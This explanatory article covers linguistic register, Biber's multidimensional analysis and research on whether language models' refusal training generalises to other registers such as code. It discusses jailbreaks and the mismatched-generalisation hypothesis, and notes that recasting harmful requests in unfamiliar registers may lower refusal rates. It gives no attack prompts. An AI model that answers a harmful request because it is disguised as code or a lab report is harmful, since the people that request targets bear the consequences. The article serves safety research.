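# How register and genre inside language models affect when safety behaviour applies

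## What register is and how models are trained to refuse

A register is a variety of language tied to a situation of use, such as conversation, academic prose or cooking instructions. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text in almost every written register. Developers then train them to refuse harmful requests, mostly using examples that look like one person asking a chatbot for something. Models now do much of their work outside chat, writing programs and operating other software, so it matters whether they still refuse when a harmful request takes another form.

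### Register, genre and style

The definitions come from corpus linguistics, the study of language through large collections of text. Biber and Conrad, in *Register, Genre, and Style*, define a register as "a variety associated with a particular situation of use". Linguists describe a register by setting out the situation, counting the words and structures common in it, and explaining why they suit it. Friends in conversation say "I" and "you" and ask questions because they are talking to each other. A news reporter addresses nobody in particular, so news reports contain few of these pronouns and questions.

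Suppose a loaf fails to rise because the yeast was old. The baker might say to a friend, "My bread didn't rise. Do you think the yeast was dead?" A baking guide might read, "Check the date on the yeast. Old yeast will not raise the dough." A lab report might read, "The dough showed no increase in volume, consistent with a loss of yeast viability." All three convey roughly the same fact. The remark to the friend uses personal pronouns and a question, the guide uses a command, and the lab report describes events with nouns such as "increase" and "loss" and mentions no people.

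Each of these features appears in more than one register, but in different proportions. News reports contain pronouns, for example, but fewer than conversation does. This is why Biber's method, multidimensional analysis, uses counts of many grammatical features at once.

Genre concerns the conventional structure of a whole text, such as a recipe's title, list of ingredients and numbered steps. A genre marker like these may occur only once, often at the beginning or end. Style, in Biber and Conrad's sense, covers features that reflect the taste of an author or period and have no particular function in the situation. Two novelists could describe the failed loaf in very different sentences purely from preference.

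Registers can be broad or narrow. Academic prose is one, and so are the methods sections of medical research articles, so a finding about "register" in language models depends on how finely the researcher divided the categories. Researchers also use the terms loosely. In *Computational Register Analysis and Synthesis*, Argamon (2019) complains that computing researchers often treat "register", "genre" and "text type" as interchangeable and pick whatever categories a collection of texts supplies. He insists that the situation defines a register first and the linguistic features only second. Machine-learning papers about "genre" have therefore often measured register, or some mixture of the two.

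### Program code as a candidate register

Code also has a situation of use. Programmers write it partly for the colleagues who will maintain it, and some of its regularities seem to come from that. In *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora*, Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu (2018) asked why Java is so much more predictable than English, word for word. They tried to discount the effect of Java's strict grammar, for instance by removing the small fixed vocabulary that carries grammatical structure (keywords and operators in Java, articles and conjunctions in English) and by comparing the two languages as parse trees. Java was still more repetitive. Technical, legal and instructional English, and the English of foreign learners, showed similar repetition. So part of the pattern comes from writers' choices. They may make these choices because code is hard to read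 and mistakes in it can have serious consequences, though the researchers describe their evidence as consistent with this reason but not conclusive. Register analysis looks for features that writers choose to suit a situation.

The comparison is imperfect in two ways. First, a program has both a human reader, who works out what it means, and a machine that runs it, whereas natural language has only the human reader (Monperrus 2026, *Knowledge as Code*). *NatGen* (2022) describes the same split as two channels. For example, in the line `if yeast.age_days > 365: dough.rises = False`, the names "yeast" and "dough" help a person, but the machine would do the same thing if they were renamed "x" and "y" throughout.

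Grammar is the other difficulty with treating code as a register. Registers of English share one grammar and differ in how often they use each construction, but a Python file contains constructions that occur in no English register, and its grammar permits only one parse. Code is closer to a foreign language in this respect. Biber and Conrad also restrict the word "text" to natural language, which leaves code outside their scheme as written. Code can still fairly be called a candidate register, but a model that refuses less often in code might be responding to the formal grammar rather than the situation. Much real material is also mixed. Source files contain English comments, and JSON, a common format for exchanging data, has a strict grammar but no instructions for a machine to execute.

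### How a base model learns from every register

Pretraining gives a language model the opening of a document and adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next token (a word or a piece of one) more probable. *The persona selection model*, a 2026 post by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, lists a book, a news article, a piece of code and a forum conversation as typical documents. The result is a base model, which continues text and has no particular habit of helping or refusing anyone. To continue a document well, it has to match the document's language, whether that is the language of a forum thread or a lab report. This is a reason to expect that models keep track of register, but it doesn't show that they do.

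Most developers keep their training data private, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the pretraining data for the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 family of models. The mix contains 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 76.1% are from web pages, 13.6% from academic documents and 6.89% from code on GitHub. Most of the rest comes from mathematics and encyclopedias.

Web pages vary widely in register. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) used an English web collection in which an automatic classifier had labelled documents by register. It held about 695 billion tokens of wikis and information sites, 545 billion of news and blogs, 314 billion of discussion forums, 100 billion of recipes and other instructions, and 20 billion of lyrics and poems, with some documents carrying more than one label. They trained small models (1.71 billion parameters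 each) on single registers. The model trained only on instructions did well on questions about handling physical objects but barely beat guessing on tests of world knowledge. The model trained on narratives was stronger on social situations and weak on science. A model trained on the natural mixture of registers beat every single-register model on average. Since what a model learns to do depends partly on the registers in its training data, it is reasonable to ask whether refusal does too.

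### How post-training teaches refusal

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers arrange text as dialogues between a user and an assistant, and the model learns to write the assistant's turns. Post-training for Olmo 3 Instruct, the chat version, has three stages. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model a prompt with a good answer and makes that answer more probable. Preference tuning gives it a better and a worse answer to the same prompt and widens the gap between their probabilities. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

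Models are taught refusal as one more kind of good answer. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) uses simple safety datasets in which each harmful prompt comes with a short refusal drawn at random from 20 fixed sentences, such as "I can't assist with that". The datasets also include two harmless prompts for every harmful one, which matters because a model trained only on refusals could do well in training by refusing everything.

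Such examples make up a small part of the training data. Ettinger and colleagues list 2,152,112 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, of which three safety datasets supply 110,295, about 5%. The same three supply about 10% of the prompts in preference tuning. *WildGuard* (2024) describes the training portion of one of them as 48,783 standalone prompts and 37,976 prompts with responses, some taken from real exchanges between people and chatbots. It includes direct and disguised requests, both harmless and harmful, but they are all things people type to a chatbot.

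Olmo's fine-tuning mix also contains roughly 329,000 coding prompts and 228,000 tool-use prompts, in which the model calls other software. These are mainly meant to make the model competent at those tasks. Some of the tool-use examples include refusals, but the model refuses because it lacks the information or tools it needs, not because the request is harmful. Judging by these categories alone, a model can get a lot of practice at writing code and very little at refusing to write it.

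### Mismatched generalisation

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why safety training fails against jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get a model to answer what it would normally refuse. The first is competing objectives, where training to follow instructions can conflict with training to be safe. The second is mismatched generalisation, where "safety training fails to generalize to a domain for which capabilities exist". Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training, so there should be inputs that a model understands but never learned to refuse. Wei et al. predicted that larger models could make this problem worse, because their capabilities would extend to more areas that safety training had not covered.

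Wei and colleagues tested the idea by using it to design attacks on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, and the attacks worked. This is good evidence that the safety training of the time had gaps, but weaker evidence about why, because the safety data were not public and they could only say that such inputs were "likely" missing from them. Many of their inputs also differed from an ordinary request much more than a lab report differs from a conversation.

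Later work kept the hypothesis and moved it closer to register. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) restates it in terms of the domains of language that training covers, but notes that the reasons for particular failures remain poorly understood. In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) found that inputs with the same meaning but different structure still produced different safety outcomes. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) again attributes failures to safety data that is narrower than the capability data. None of these papers establishes whether an ordinary change of register is enough to cause a failure.

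### Measuring refusal

The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, according to a stated judge, which may be a person or another model. The two rates need not add up to 100%, because some responses are neither refusals nor harmful answers. Wei and colleagues sorted responses into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases, where the model misunderstood the request or strayed from it. If a model refuses 70 of 100 harmful requests, gives harmful answers to 10 and gives unclear responses to 20, its refusal rate is 70% and its attack success rate is 10%. Rewriting requests in a register that a model handles badly can therefore lower the refusal rate without producing any more harmful answers.

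Both rates also depend on the requests used to measure them. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), fine-tuning on 40,000 safety examples cut attack success rates from 19–38% to 1–2.5% on three benchmarks, and just 700 well-chosen examples did about as well. Testing whether the reduction extends to registers missing from those benchmarks requires a separate measurement.

### Looking inside the model

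Researchers cannot determine from behaviour alone what a model has detected about its input, so they look at its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing text. Each token has a vector, or list of numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer computes a result from this vector and information from earlier tokens, then adds that result to the vector. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

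A probe is a simple classifier trained on these vectors. To build one for register, a researcher collects activations from, say, conversations and lab reports, and fits a weight for each number in the vector so that the weighted sum is high for one and low for the other. If the probe works on texts it was not trained on, the activations contain information that separates the two groups. The probe may still be separating them by topic or length rather than register, so the choice of texts matters. A working probe also does not show whether the model uses this information.

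Steering comes closer to answering that question. The RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes it as manipulating a model's internal state without further training. The researcher adds a multiple of a chosen vector to the residual stream while the model runs and observes the output. If adding a "refusal direction" makes the model refuse harmless requests, that direction has a causal effect on refusal, at least at the strength applied.

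### Three claims that need separate evidence

"Safety depends on register" combines three separate claims. The encoding claim is that models represent register in their activations. The mechanism claim is that whatever produces refusal inside the model is sensitive to register. The behaviour claim is that changing only the register of a request changes what the model does. Probes provide evidence about the encoding claim, steering and comparisons of activations provide evidence about the mechanism claim, and matched pairs of requests provide evidence about the behaviour claim.

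A toy model shows how much the two claims differ. Its residual stream has only two numbers. The first, r, is +1 for chat and −1 for a lab report, and the second, d, measures how dangerous the request is. A probe can read the register from r without error, so the claim that the model encodes register is true. We can now compare two possible rules for refusing.

| Request | r | d | Refuse if d > 0.5 | Refuse if d + 0.4r > 0.5 |
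|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful, chat | +1 | 1.0 | refuses (1.0) | refuses (1.4) |
| Plainly harmful, lab report | −1 | 1.0 | refuses (1.0) | refuses (0.6) |
| Borderline, chat | +1 | 0.7 | refuses (0.7) | refuses (1.1) |
| Borderline, lab report | −1 | 0.7 | refuses (0.7) | answers (0.3) |

If the rule uses d alone, register can be read perfectly from the activations but has no effect on refusal or behaviour. The claim about encoding is then true, and the claims about mechanism and behaviour are false. If the rule adds 0.4r, register affects the mechanism for every request but changes behaviour only for the borderline one. A researcher who counted refusals only on plainly harmful requests would find no effect of register.

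Register could also change behaviour by affecting how well the model recognises danger. Suppose the toy model keeps the rule that uses d alone but underestimates danger in lab reports, so that the same harmful request scores 1.0 in chat and 0.3 in a report. The model would answer the request when it appears in a report. The refusal rule would still work as before, but the estimate of danger would be wrong, so the problem would need a different fix.

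## Measuring register in text with multidimensional analysis

In the toy model, register was a single number, +1 for chat and −1 for a lab report. Real texts differ by degree and in several ways at once. A personal letter is usually chattier than a textbook but less chatty than a phone call, and it may or may not tell a story. Biber's multidimensional analysis (1988) measures these differences. A researcher can use it to check whether, and by how much, two versions of a request differ in register.

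### From feature counts to dimensions

Biber began with British English texts in 23 categories. Fifteen were kinds of published writing, such as press reports, official documents, academic prose and romantic fiction. Six were kinds of speech, from face-to-face conversation to planned speeches, and two were personal and professional letters. He called the categories genres, though most are registers in the sense used here.

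Biber chose 67 features of grammar and vocabulary whose functions linguists had already studied, and used a program to count them in each text. Longer texts tend to contain more of each feature, so he converted the counts to rates per 1,000 words. For example, a text with 30 contractions in 2,000 words has a rate of 15.

The next step was factor analysis, a statistical technique for finding features that rise and fall together. Texts with many contractions also tend to use "you" a lot, while texts with many nouns tend to have many prepositions and few contractions. Factor analysis accounts for these correlations with a few underlying variables, called factors, and gives each feature a loading between −1 and 1 on each factor. If there were only one factor, the correlation between two features would equal the product of their loadings. Contractions with a loading of 0.9 and "you" with 0.8 would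 correlate at 0.72, and nouns with −0.8 would correlate with contractions at −0.72. The program searches for the loadings that best reproduce all the correlations. CMU TextStat's *Introduction to the mda.biber R package*, a guide to software for the method, recommends at least five texts per feature, or 335 for Biber's 67 features.

The factor analysis produces a table of loadings but doesn't name the factors. Biber interpreted each factor by looking at what its features had in common and which registers they were most frequent in. The table below shows some of the features that *Conversation and speech in American English*, a teaching unit on the method, lists for each dimension.

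| Dimension | Features that raise the score | Features that lower it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Involved or informational | contractions, "I", "you", present tense, verbs of thought such as "think" | nouns, prepositions, long words, varied vocabulary |
| 2. Narrative or not | past tense, "he" and "she", verbs of speaking such as "say" | none |
| 3. Explicit or situation-dependent reference | relative clauses with "who" or "which", nouns ending in "-tion" or "-ity" | adverbs of time and place |
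| 4. Overt persuasion | "should", "will", "if", verbs such as "urge" | none |
| 5. Abstract or not | passives, linking words such as "therefore" | none |
| 6. Elaboration in real time | "that" clauses, "this" and "these" before a noun | none |

Biber also found a seventh factor, but its only strong feature was the use of "seem" and "appear", and the studies of language models described below leave it out.

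The baker's eleven-word remark to a friend, "My bread didn't rise. Do you think the yeast was dead?", has at least seven of the 23 features that raise Dimension 1, including a contraction, "my", "you", "think" and the missing "that" after "think". The lab report's sentence about the dough is mostly nouns and prepositions, which lower the score. But its verb, "showed", is on the list of verbs of thought, even though the sentence doesn't describe thinking. Counting by word lists produces errors like this, and researchers rely on them being small and evenly spread across texts.

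Argamon reports that researchers who repeated Biber's analysis on collections other than his original 23 categories found substantially the same dimensions, and sometimes additional ones. Blogs, for instance, also varied in how directly they addressed the reader.

### Scoring a text

To place a text on a dimension, a researcher first standardises each rate:

z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

Here x is the feature's rate in the text, and the mean and standard deviation come from a reference collection. Without this standardization, nouns would outweigh contractions because they are far more common. The researcher then adds the z-scores of the features with positive loadings and subtracts those of the features with negative loadings. The loading determines only whether a feature is included and with which sign, so all the included features on a dimension count equally.

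The following example scores a conversation and an official document on a cut-down Dimension 1 with four features. All the figures are invented.

| Feature | Sign | Mean | Standard deviation | Conversation: rate (z) | Official document: rate (z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractions | + | 15 | 20 | 45 (1.5) | 0 (−0.75) |
| "You" | + | 10 | 15 | 31 (1.4) | 1 (−0.6) |
| Nouns | − | 180 | 40 | 140 (−1.0) | 220 (1.0) |
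| Prepositions | − | 110 | 25 | 85 (−1.0) | 150 (1.6) |

The conversation scores 1.5 + 1.4 − (−1.0) − (−1.0) = 4.9. The document scores −0.75 − 0.6 − 1.0 − 1.6 = −3.95. Having few nouns raises the conversation's score just as having many contractions does.

The full Dimension 1 has 28 features, so real scores spread more widely. In the University of Bamberg's *Dimensions of English*, a plot of Biber's results shows face-to-face conversations scoring between 30 and 35 and official documents below −15. A text that scores 33 is on average about 1.2 standard deviations from the mean on each of the 28 features. Personal letters score higher than interviews and prepared speeches, so the dimension does not simply separate speech from writing.

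In a short text, one word can change a z-score a lot. One contraction in a 20-word message is a rate of 50 per 1,000 words, which gives a z-score of 1.75 with the figures above. If the writer spells out the contraction, the z-score drops to −0.75. Argamon describes how Clarke and Grieve dealt with this problem in a 2017 study of 16,914 tweets. They recorded only whether each feature was present or absent and used a related technique designed for categories. Their first dimension mostly reflected tweet length, so they set it aside. Requests to chatbots are often as short as tweets, so scoring them will raise the same problem.

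### The dispute over the method

Linguists have disagreed about how well the 1988 dimensions work on texts unlike the ones Biber analysed. In *A multidimensional analysis of style in Mudrooroo Nyoongah's prose works*, Watson (1994) applied them to a single Aboriginal Australian author, to look for a change of style connected with the open recognition of the author's Aboriginality and to assess how useful Biber's model was. Biber replied in 1995 with an article on the roles of computation, statistics and interpretation in the method. Watson's case was a hard one for the model because Biber built the dimensions to separate registers, and a change within one novelist's prose is closer to what Biber and Conrad call style.

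Deterding later raised a broader objection when reviewing a collection of multidimensional studies, and thought that Biber's influence had created an orthodoxy that other researchers hesitated to challenge. In one of the studies, texts about American nuclear arms policy scored far higher on the persuasion dimension than any register Biber had analysed, yet the study's author seemed reluctant to question the model. Deterding accepted that fixed dimensions make texts easier to compare, but suggested that many studies would do better with other combinations of features.

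An extreme score can mean that a text is unusual, or that the features behind the score no longer vary together. If "should" and "if" rise and fall together in one collection but not in another, their sum measures a single property only in the first collection, and a mixture of properties in the other. A researcher can check for this by recomputing the correlations in the new texts. This is worth doing for text written by language models, because Biber chose the groupings before such text existed.

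Biber's work is also hard to repeat because, according to *The Multi-Feature Tagger of English (MFTE)*, the program he used to find the features is not available to other researchers. But he published its rules in detail, and Andrea Nini rebuilt the 1988 version from them.

### How well models continue a human text

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, used Nini's program to test whether 16 models could keep up the style of a human-written text. They gave each model the first 500 words of texts from a varied collection of British English and compared its continuations with what the human authors wrote next. Base models just continued the text, but post-trained models tended to treat it as a task, for example by summarising it or answering questions in it, so the researchers had to instruct them to continue in the same manner and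 style.

Human authors drift too, and the second parts of their texts scored on average 1.5 points lower on Dimension 1 than the first parts. The researchers therefore divided each model's average difference from the human continuation by the standard error of the difference between the two human parts. If a model's continuations scored 6 points lower than the human ones and the standard error were 0.3, the normalised shift would be 20. A standard error shrinks as the number of texts grows, so a shift of 20 doesn't mean that the model drifted 20 times as far as a person would. For an overall ranking, the researchers squared the shifts on the six dimensions, added them up and took the square root.

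Most models wrote English that was more informational and less abstract than the original. They matched the original fairly well on narrative and real-time elaboration. Their most consistent errors were on Dimension 3, which Milička and colleagues describe as a shift towards explicit reference. Their list of dimensions puts explicit reference at the negative end, but Biber's loadings put it at the positive end, so the size of this shift is more certain than its direction.

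Base models often came closer to human writing than models with post-training. The 405-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 came closest overall, and its average shift was comparable to the difference between the two parts of the human texts. An old OpenAI base model, davinci-002, did well on Dimension 3, where most other models failed. The post-trained version of Llama failed completely on some texts, where its continuations clustered around −30 on Dimension 1, far more informational than a typical official document.

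This result may show that post-training narrows the range of registers a model can write, but it could also reflect prompting, because the models with post-training received an instruction and the base models did not. Prompts alone can have a large effect. When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo ChatGPT's long system prompt, its style shifted a lot in almost every kind of text and ended up closer to GPT-4 Turbo's than to its own style under the short instruction. Another comparison tested GPT-3.5 Turbo in chat mode and in a mode that continues text. On the first two dimensions, the two versions differed mainly in fiction and were about the same in press and academic writing. Both had been through reinforcement learning, so neither was a true base model.

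The Czech results were worse. The Czech version of the method uses 137 features and eight dimensions, compared with six dimensions in English. The best model, Claude 3 Opus, had an overall shift of nearly 40, which even the worst models in English barely exceeded. The two extra dimensions would increase the total by only about 15% if the typical shift stayed the same, which is too little to explain the gap. Most base models could not write coherent Czech, so the study provides little evidence on whether post-training has the same effect in Czech.

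The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier and are no longer the strongest. However, Milička and colleagues found that newer and larger models were not necessarily better at matching human style, so current models may still have the problem.

### How well models write from a description

A 500-word sample already shows a model the register it has to produce. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* that continuing such a sample mainly tests what the model learned in pretraining. They instead described the situation in the prompt and left the model to work out what language would suit it. For a conversation, the prompt gave details such as the speakers' ages, their relationship and the topics, and for a news article it gave a one-sentence summary.

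The study tested seven post-trained open models on five registers: conversation, introductions to academic papers, how-to articles, amateur fiction and BBC news. Each comparison used 600 human texts and 600 model texts of about 400 tokens each, roughly the length at which Biber's features become stable.

Nieth and colleagues did not rely on dimension scores for the main comparison. They treated each text as a point with 67 coordinates, one for each standardised feature, and measured how far the cloud of model texts lay from the cloud of human texts. Their measure, maximum mean discrepancy, starts by turning the distance between any two texts into a similarity between 0 and 1:

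k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

The constant σ controls how fast similarity falls with distance. They set it from the median distance between human texts in the register. The squared discrepancy is then:

MMD² = average similarity among human texts + average similarity among model texts − 2 × average similarity between human and model texts

If the three averages are 0.60, 0.70 and 0.55, the result is 0.60 + 0.70 − (2 × 0.55) = 0.20. If people and models wrote alike, the three averages would be nearly equal and the result would be close to zero.

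This measure detects differences that don't show up in averages. If half of a model's stories were extremely chatty and half extremely formal, their average Dimension 1 score could match that of human stories that were all in between, but the discrepancy would be large. The measure also avoids Deterding's worry about fixed groupings, since it uses the features without adding them up into dimensions. But a single distance doesn't identify which features differ, so Nieth and colleagues looked at those separately.

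Two samples of human texts from the same register almost always differed by less than about 0.0025, and every model was further than that from the human texts in every register. The models were particularly far from human texts in conversation and much closer in how-to articles. Qwen models came closest in conversation, fiction and news, and Apertus 70B came closest in academic introductions and how-to articles. Larger models did not always come closer than smaller ones, and the small Qwen 3 8B did relatively well in almost every register. Adding up to three human examples to the prompt usually helped only a little. Rewording the prompt, which the researchers tested only for conversation, changed the distances but not the order of the models.

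All seven models wrote conversations that were less involved than real ones. They used longer words than people in every register and, with one exception, more nouns with endings such as "-tion" and "-ity". These nouns raise Dimension 3, which fits Milička and colleagues' description of a shift towards explicit reference. A simple classifier using the 67 features could tell human from model text with 92% to 99% accuracy when trained on one register, and 88% when trained on all five.

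Nieth and colleagues suggest that post-training is one cause. Apertus had about 4 million post-training examples, compared with over 10 million for Llama 3.3, and was closer to human writing in four of five registers. The two models also differ in pretraining data and methods, so this comparison is weak evidence. The study included no base models, because they tend not to follow instructions.

Neither study measured refusal, but the results matter for designing tests of it. A model could write everything in the same informational style and still refuse harmful requests in any register. If researchers ask a language model to rewrite harmful requests as casual conversation, the rewrites will probably be less conversational than what a person would type. A weak effect on refusal might then mean only that the register had barely changed. Scoring the rewrites would show whether it had, if they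 were long enough or the researchers pooled many of them.

### Why the features do not fit code

Most of Biber's features have no counterpart in a program. Python has no past tense, contractions or relative clauses. With the invented figures above, every program without contractions gets the same contraction z-score, −0.75, so the feature can't distinguish a test file from a configuration file.

Accidental matches with Python keywords are a worse problem. In the line `if yeast.age_days > 365: dough.rises = False`, "if" counts towards persuasion. The lists in *Conversation and speech in American English* also include "while" and "else" as signs of abstract writing, and "assert" as a sign of narrative. A program that checks many conditions could therefore score as highly persuasive. More careful software might avoid some of these matches, but it would still need a definition of a word to compute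 rates per 1,000 words, and `dough.rises` could reasonably be one word or two.

Preparing the texts causes further damage. Nieth and colleagues replaced line breaks and indentation with single spaces in all their web texts. This is sensible for prose, but it can destroy a Python program, where indentation shows which lines belong to which condition. They also dropped stories with more than about 0.2 punctuation marks per word. The yeast line has five symbols and seven words or numbers, a ratio of about 0.7.

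Features used for both prose and code would need to mean roughly the same thing in each. Repetition and the shape of parse trees are candidates, since Casalnuovo and colleagues have already compared Java and English on these measures. Others could be line length, name length, how often a text refers back to something it has introduced, and how much of it addresses a human reader directly, as comments do. Clarke and Grieve set a precedent for extending the list when they added hashtags and web addresses for their study of tweets.

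The researcher would then have to run a new factor analysis on a collection containing both kinds of text. With 100 features, the five-to-one rule requires at least 500 texts. The first factor might only separate code from prose, much as Clarke and Grieve's first dimension mostly reflected text length. To find anything like register within code, the collection would need programs in one language written for different situations, such as tutorials, tests, configuration files and quick scripts, so that the grammar stays fixed while the situation changes. The same design could help show whether models respond to code's formal grammar or to its situation of use.

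### From text to activations

Argamon suggested in 2019 that researchers compare Biber's dimensions with the internal representations of neural networks that rewrite text from one style into another. He thought the comparison might help them work out how a representation of language should be organised to capture differences between situations. He did not give a procedure, but there are at least two ways to make the comparison with a current language model.

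One method is to look for Biber's scores in the model's activations. A researcher scores several thousand texts on Dimension 1, runs each through the model, and averages the residual stream at a chosen layer over all the tokens to get one vector, h, per text. Linear regression then finds the weights w and the constant b that bring w·h + b as close as possible to the texts' scores. This probe predicts a text's position on a scale, whereas a genre probe picks a category.

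The researcher should test the probe on registers missing from its training data, because a probe that had only learned the average score for letters, news and fiction would probably do badly on interviews. Versions of the same content in several registers, like the three accounts of the failed loaf, would help rule out a probe that tracks topic instead. The researcher could then steer the model with w. If that raises the output's score on Dimension 1 and leaves its narrative score roughly unchanged, the model probably uses that direction for something close to involvement.

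The other approach is to run the factor analysis on the activations themselves and compare the resulting factors with Biber's. This makes fewer assumptions about how the model divides up register but needs far more data. For a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, the five-to-one rule requires 20,480 texts. The researcher could instead use sparse autoencoder features, which are directions that a trained tool extracts from the activations, each active on only a few inputs. By default, the software that CMU TextStat describes drops any variable that does not have a correlation of at least 0.20 with another. Rarely active features could easily fail that test, including some that respond to a particular register.

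Either approach needs a further experiment to test whether register affects refusal. The researcher would write several versions of each harmful request, varying their position along a dimension while keeping the harm the same, then record w·h for each version and see whether refusal changes with it. In the toy model, this corresponds to estimating the coefficient of r, which is 0.4. Most such requests would be too short to score reliably by counting features. A probe trained on long texts can still score them, but the researcher would have to check that its scores mean the same thing for short prompts, for example by comparing them with people's judgements of how conversational the prompts are.

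## Evidence that models represent register internally

The toy model's residual stream contained a number for register by design. Real models have no such built-in number, so researchers use probes and steering to find out whether they learn anything like it during training.

### Probes for genre

Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (*Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, 2025) tested whether probes could tell a text's genre from the activations of the open model Mistral-7B. They wrote 669 prompts to produce varied kinds of text and had the chat version of Mistral answer them. GPT-4 Turbo divided the answers into chunks, mostly paragraphs, and gave each chunk one of five genre labels. People then reviewed the labels and removed the mistakes. The dataset has 1,159 chunks of instruction, 699 of explanation, 548 of speech, 542 of narrative and 290 of code.

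They also used 23,323 documents from the Corpus of Online Registers of English (CORE), a collection of real web pages with register labels. They merged its fine-grained labels into eight categories, which ranged in size from 6,992 news reports to 214 instructional texts.

The researchers ran each text through Mistral-7B and averaged each layer's activations over the whole text. They trained a range of standard classifiers on 80% of the texts and tested them on the rest.

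They scored the probes by macro F1. For any one category, precision is the share of texts given that label that deserve it, and recall is the share of texts deserving the label that get it. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all categories, so small categories count as much as large ones. A classifier that called every CORE document a news report would be right 30% of the time. Its precision for news would be 0.30 and its recall 1, for an F1 of 0.46. The other seven categories would each score 0, so its macro F1 would be 0.46 / 8, or about 0.06.

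The best probes reached a macro F1 of 0.98 on the synthetic text and 0.71 on the web pages, and scores were generally higher in later layers. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues also trained the same probes on a copy of Mistral with random weights, and these scored lower on both collections.

This control is too weak to support the researchers' conclusion that the probes don't depend on spurious correlations. A random network still turns each word into a particular vector, so its averaged activations contain some information about which words a text used. Better results on the trained network show that training has made the categories easier to read, but training also makes topics easier to read. If many of the instructional chunks were about cooking, a probe could do well by detecting food. For this reason, Belinkov asks for baselines and control tasks in a 2022 review of probing, which *Nationality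 encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) follows.

Vocabulary and layout cause the same problem, especially for code. A chunk of Python has brackets, indentation and words like "def", and a probe that detected any of these would separate it from a story. Each prompt produced about six chunks, so if chunks from one answer ended up in both the training and test sets, a probe could have detected the subject of the answer.

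The result for web pages is lower but more informative, because people wrote those texts and the categories are harder to tell apart. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues ran both collections through a separate text-embedding program, which turns a text into a vector representing its content. The synthetic categories partly formed clusters, while the web categories mostly overlapped. Topic could still account for some of the 0.71, since one of the eight categories is sports reports, which a probe could identify by detecting that a text is about sport.

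### What activations add to the text

One way to check a probe is to give the same task to a text-only method. Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) included such a baseline in *Sampling Reveals Style*. They also kept the topic fairly constant by sampling 30 answers to a single prompt, with words chosen more randomly than usual. They averaged the second-to-last layer's activations over each answer to get one vector per answer.

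They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors differ most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they differ most, and so on. They kept the first two directions. To name each one, they steered the model both ways along it and asked another model for one word describing the difference in style between the resulting texts, such as "formality" or "sarcasm".

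Mallavarapu and Gu tested whether these directions meant anything to people by asking eight annotators which aspects of style they would like to control for each of 20 prompts. A direction matched if its name was close enough in meaning to an aspect an annotator had asked for. With the model Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8% of directions matched, and on average they covered 43.6% of what an annotator wanted for a prompt. Coverage could not exceed about 51.7%, because annotators usually asked for more than two aspects.

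The text-only baseline applied the same analysis to a separate program's embeddings of the 30 answers. Only 38.4% of its directions matched, and they covered 21.2% of the requests. Most of them tracked length and shared vocabulary.

So style was more prominent in Qwen's activations than in the sentence embeddings, but it may still have been easy to detect from the text itself. Sentence embeddings mainly capture meaning, and a baseline built from grammatical features like Biber's might have done much better. The activations may also have had an advantage in the naming step, because the researchers could steer the model along them but not along another program's embeddings.

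The method worked much less well on DeepSeek-7B-Chat, where only 35.3% of directions matched. Its first two directions mostly reflected layout and formatting. Mallavarapu and Gu suggest that style may still be present in the directions they discarded. They also say they did not control for length, variety of vocabulary or formatting in any model, so a direction named "formality" could partly reflect the use of bullet points.

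These results are also closer to style than to register. All 30 answers came from the same prompt and therefore the same situation.

### Two wordings of the same request

Whether a model registers how a user phrases a request matters most for refusal. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters and had GPT-4 rewrite each in two ways. One version contained hedges such as "maybe", tag questions such as "isn't it?", expressive adjectives and the word "we", all of which sociolinguists have associated with women's language. The other was direct and used "I". Annotators judged that 57 of 60 sampled rewrites asked for the same thing as the original.

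A probe on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct distinguished the two versions of each request with 98.8% accuracy at layer 5. Both versions have the same topic, so topic can't explain this result, but vocabulary can, because GPT-4 had deliberately added or removed particular words. Counting words such as "maybe" and "we" might do nearly as well as the probe.

The probe performed at chance on the token embeddings, the vectors the model starts from before its first layer. This is surprising because averaging a prompt's embeddings preserves much information about which words it contains, so a probe should have found the added words there too. The result may be due to how the researchers extracted the vectors.

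For at least some kinds of document, four models also gave simpler answers to the hedged versions of requests, and these answers were less formal. To locate the effect inside Llama, Van Koevering and Field used activation patching. While the model processed the hedged version of a request, they replaced its activations at one layer with those from the direct version and measured how much its output probabilities changed. The change was largest when the replaced layer was one of the first eight.

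This locates the effect only roughly, because replacing a whole layer transfers every difference between the two versions. In one of the paper's examples, the direct version asks for a "review" and the other for an "appraisal". The researchers also turned the layer 5 probe into a steering vector. It made the model hedge more, but the text stayed coherent only within a narrow range of steering strengths.

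### Code and pseudocode

Few studies have compared code and prose with the same content. One is *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong that describes its methods as basic and reports moderate confidence in them. It compares GPT-2 Small, an old model with 124 million parameters, with Google's Gemma 2 9B, which is about 70 times larger.

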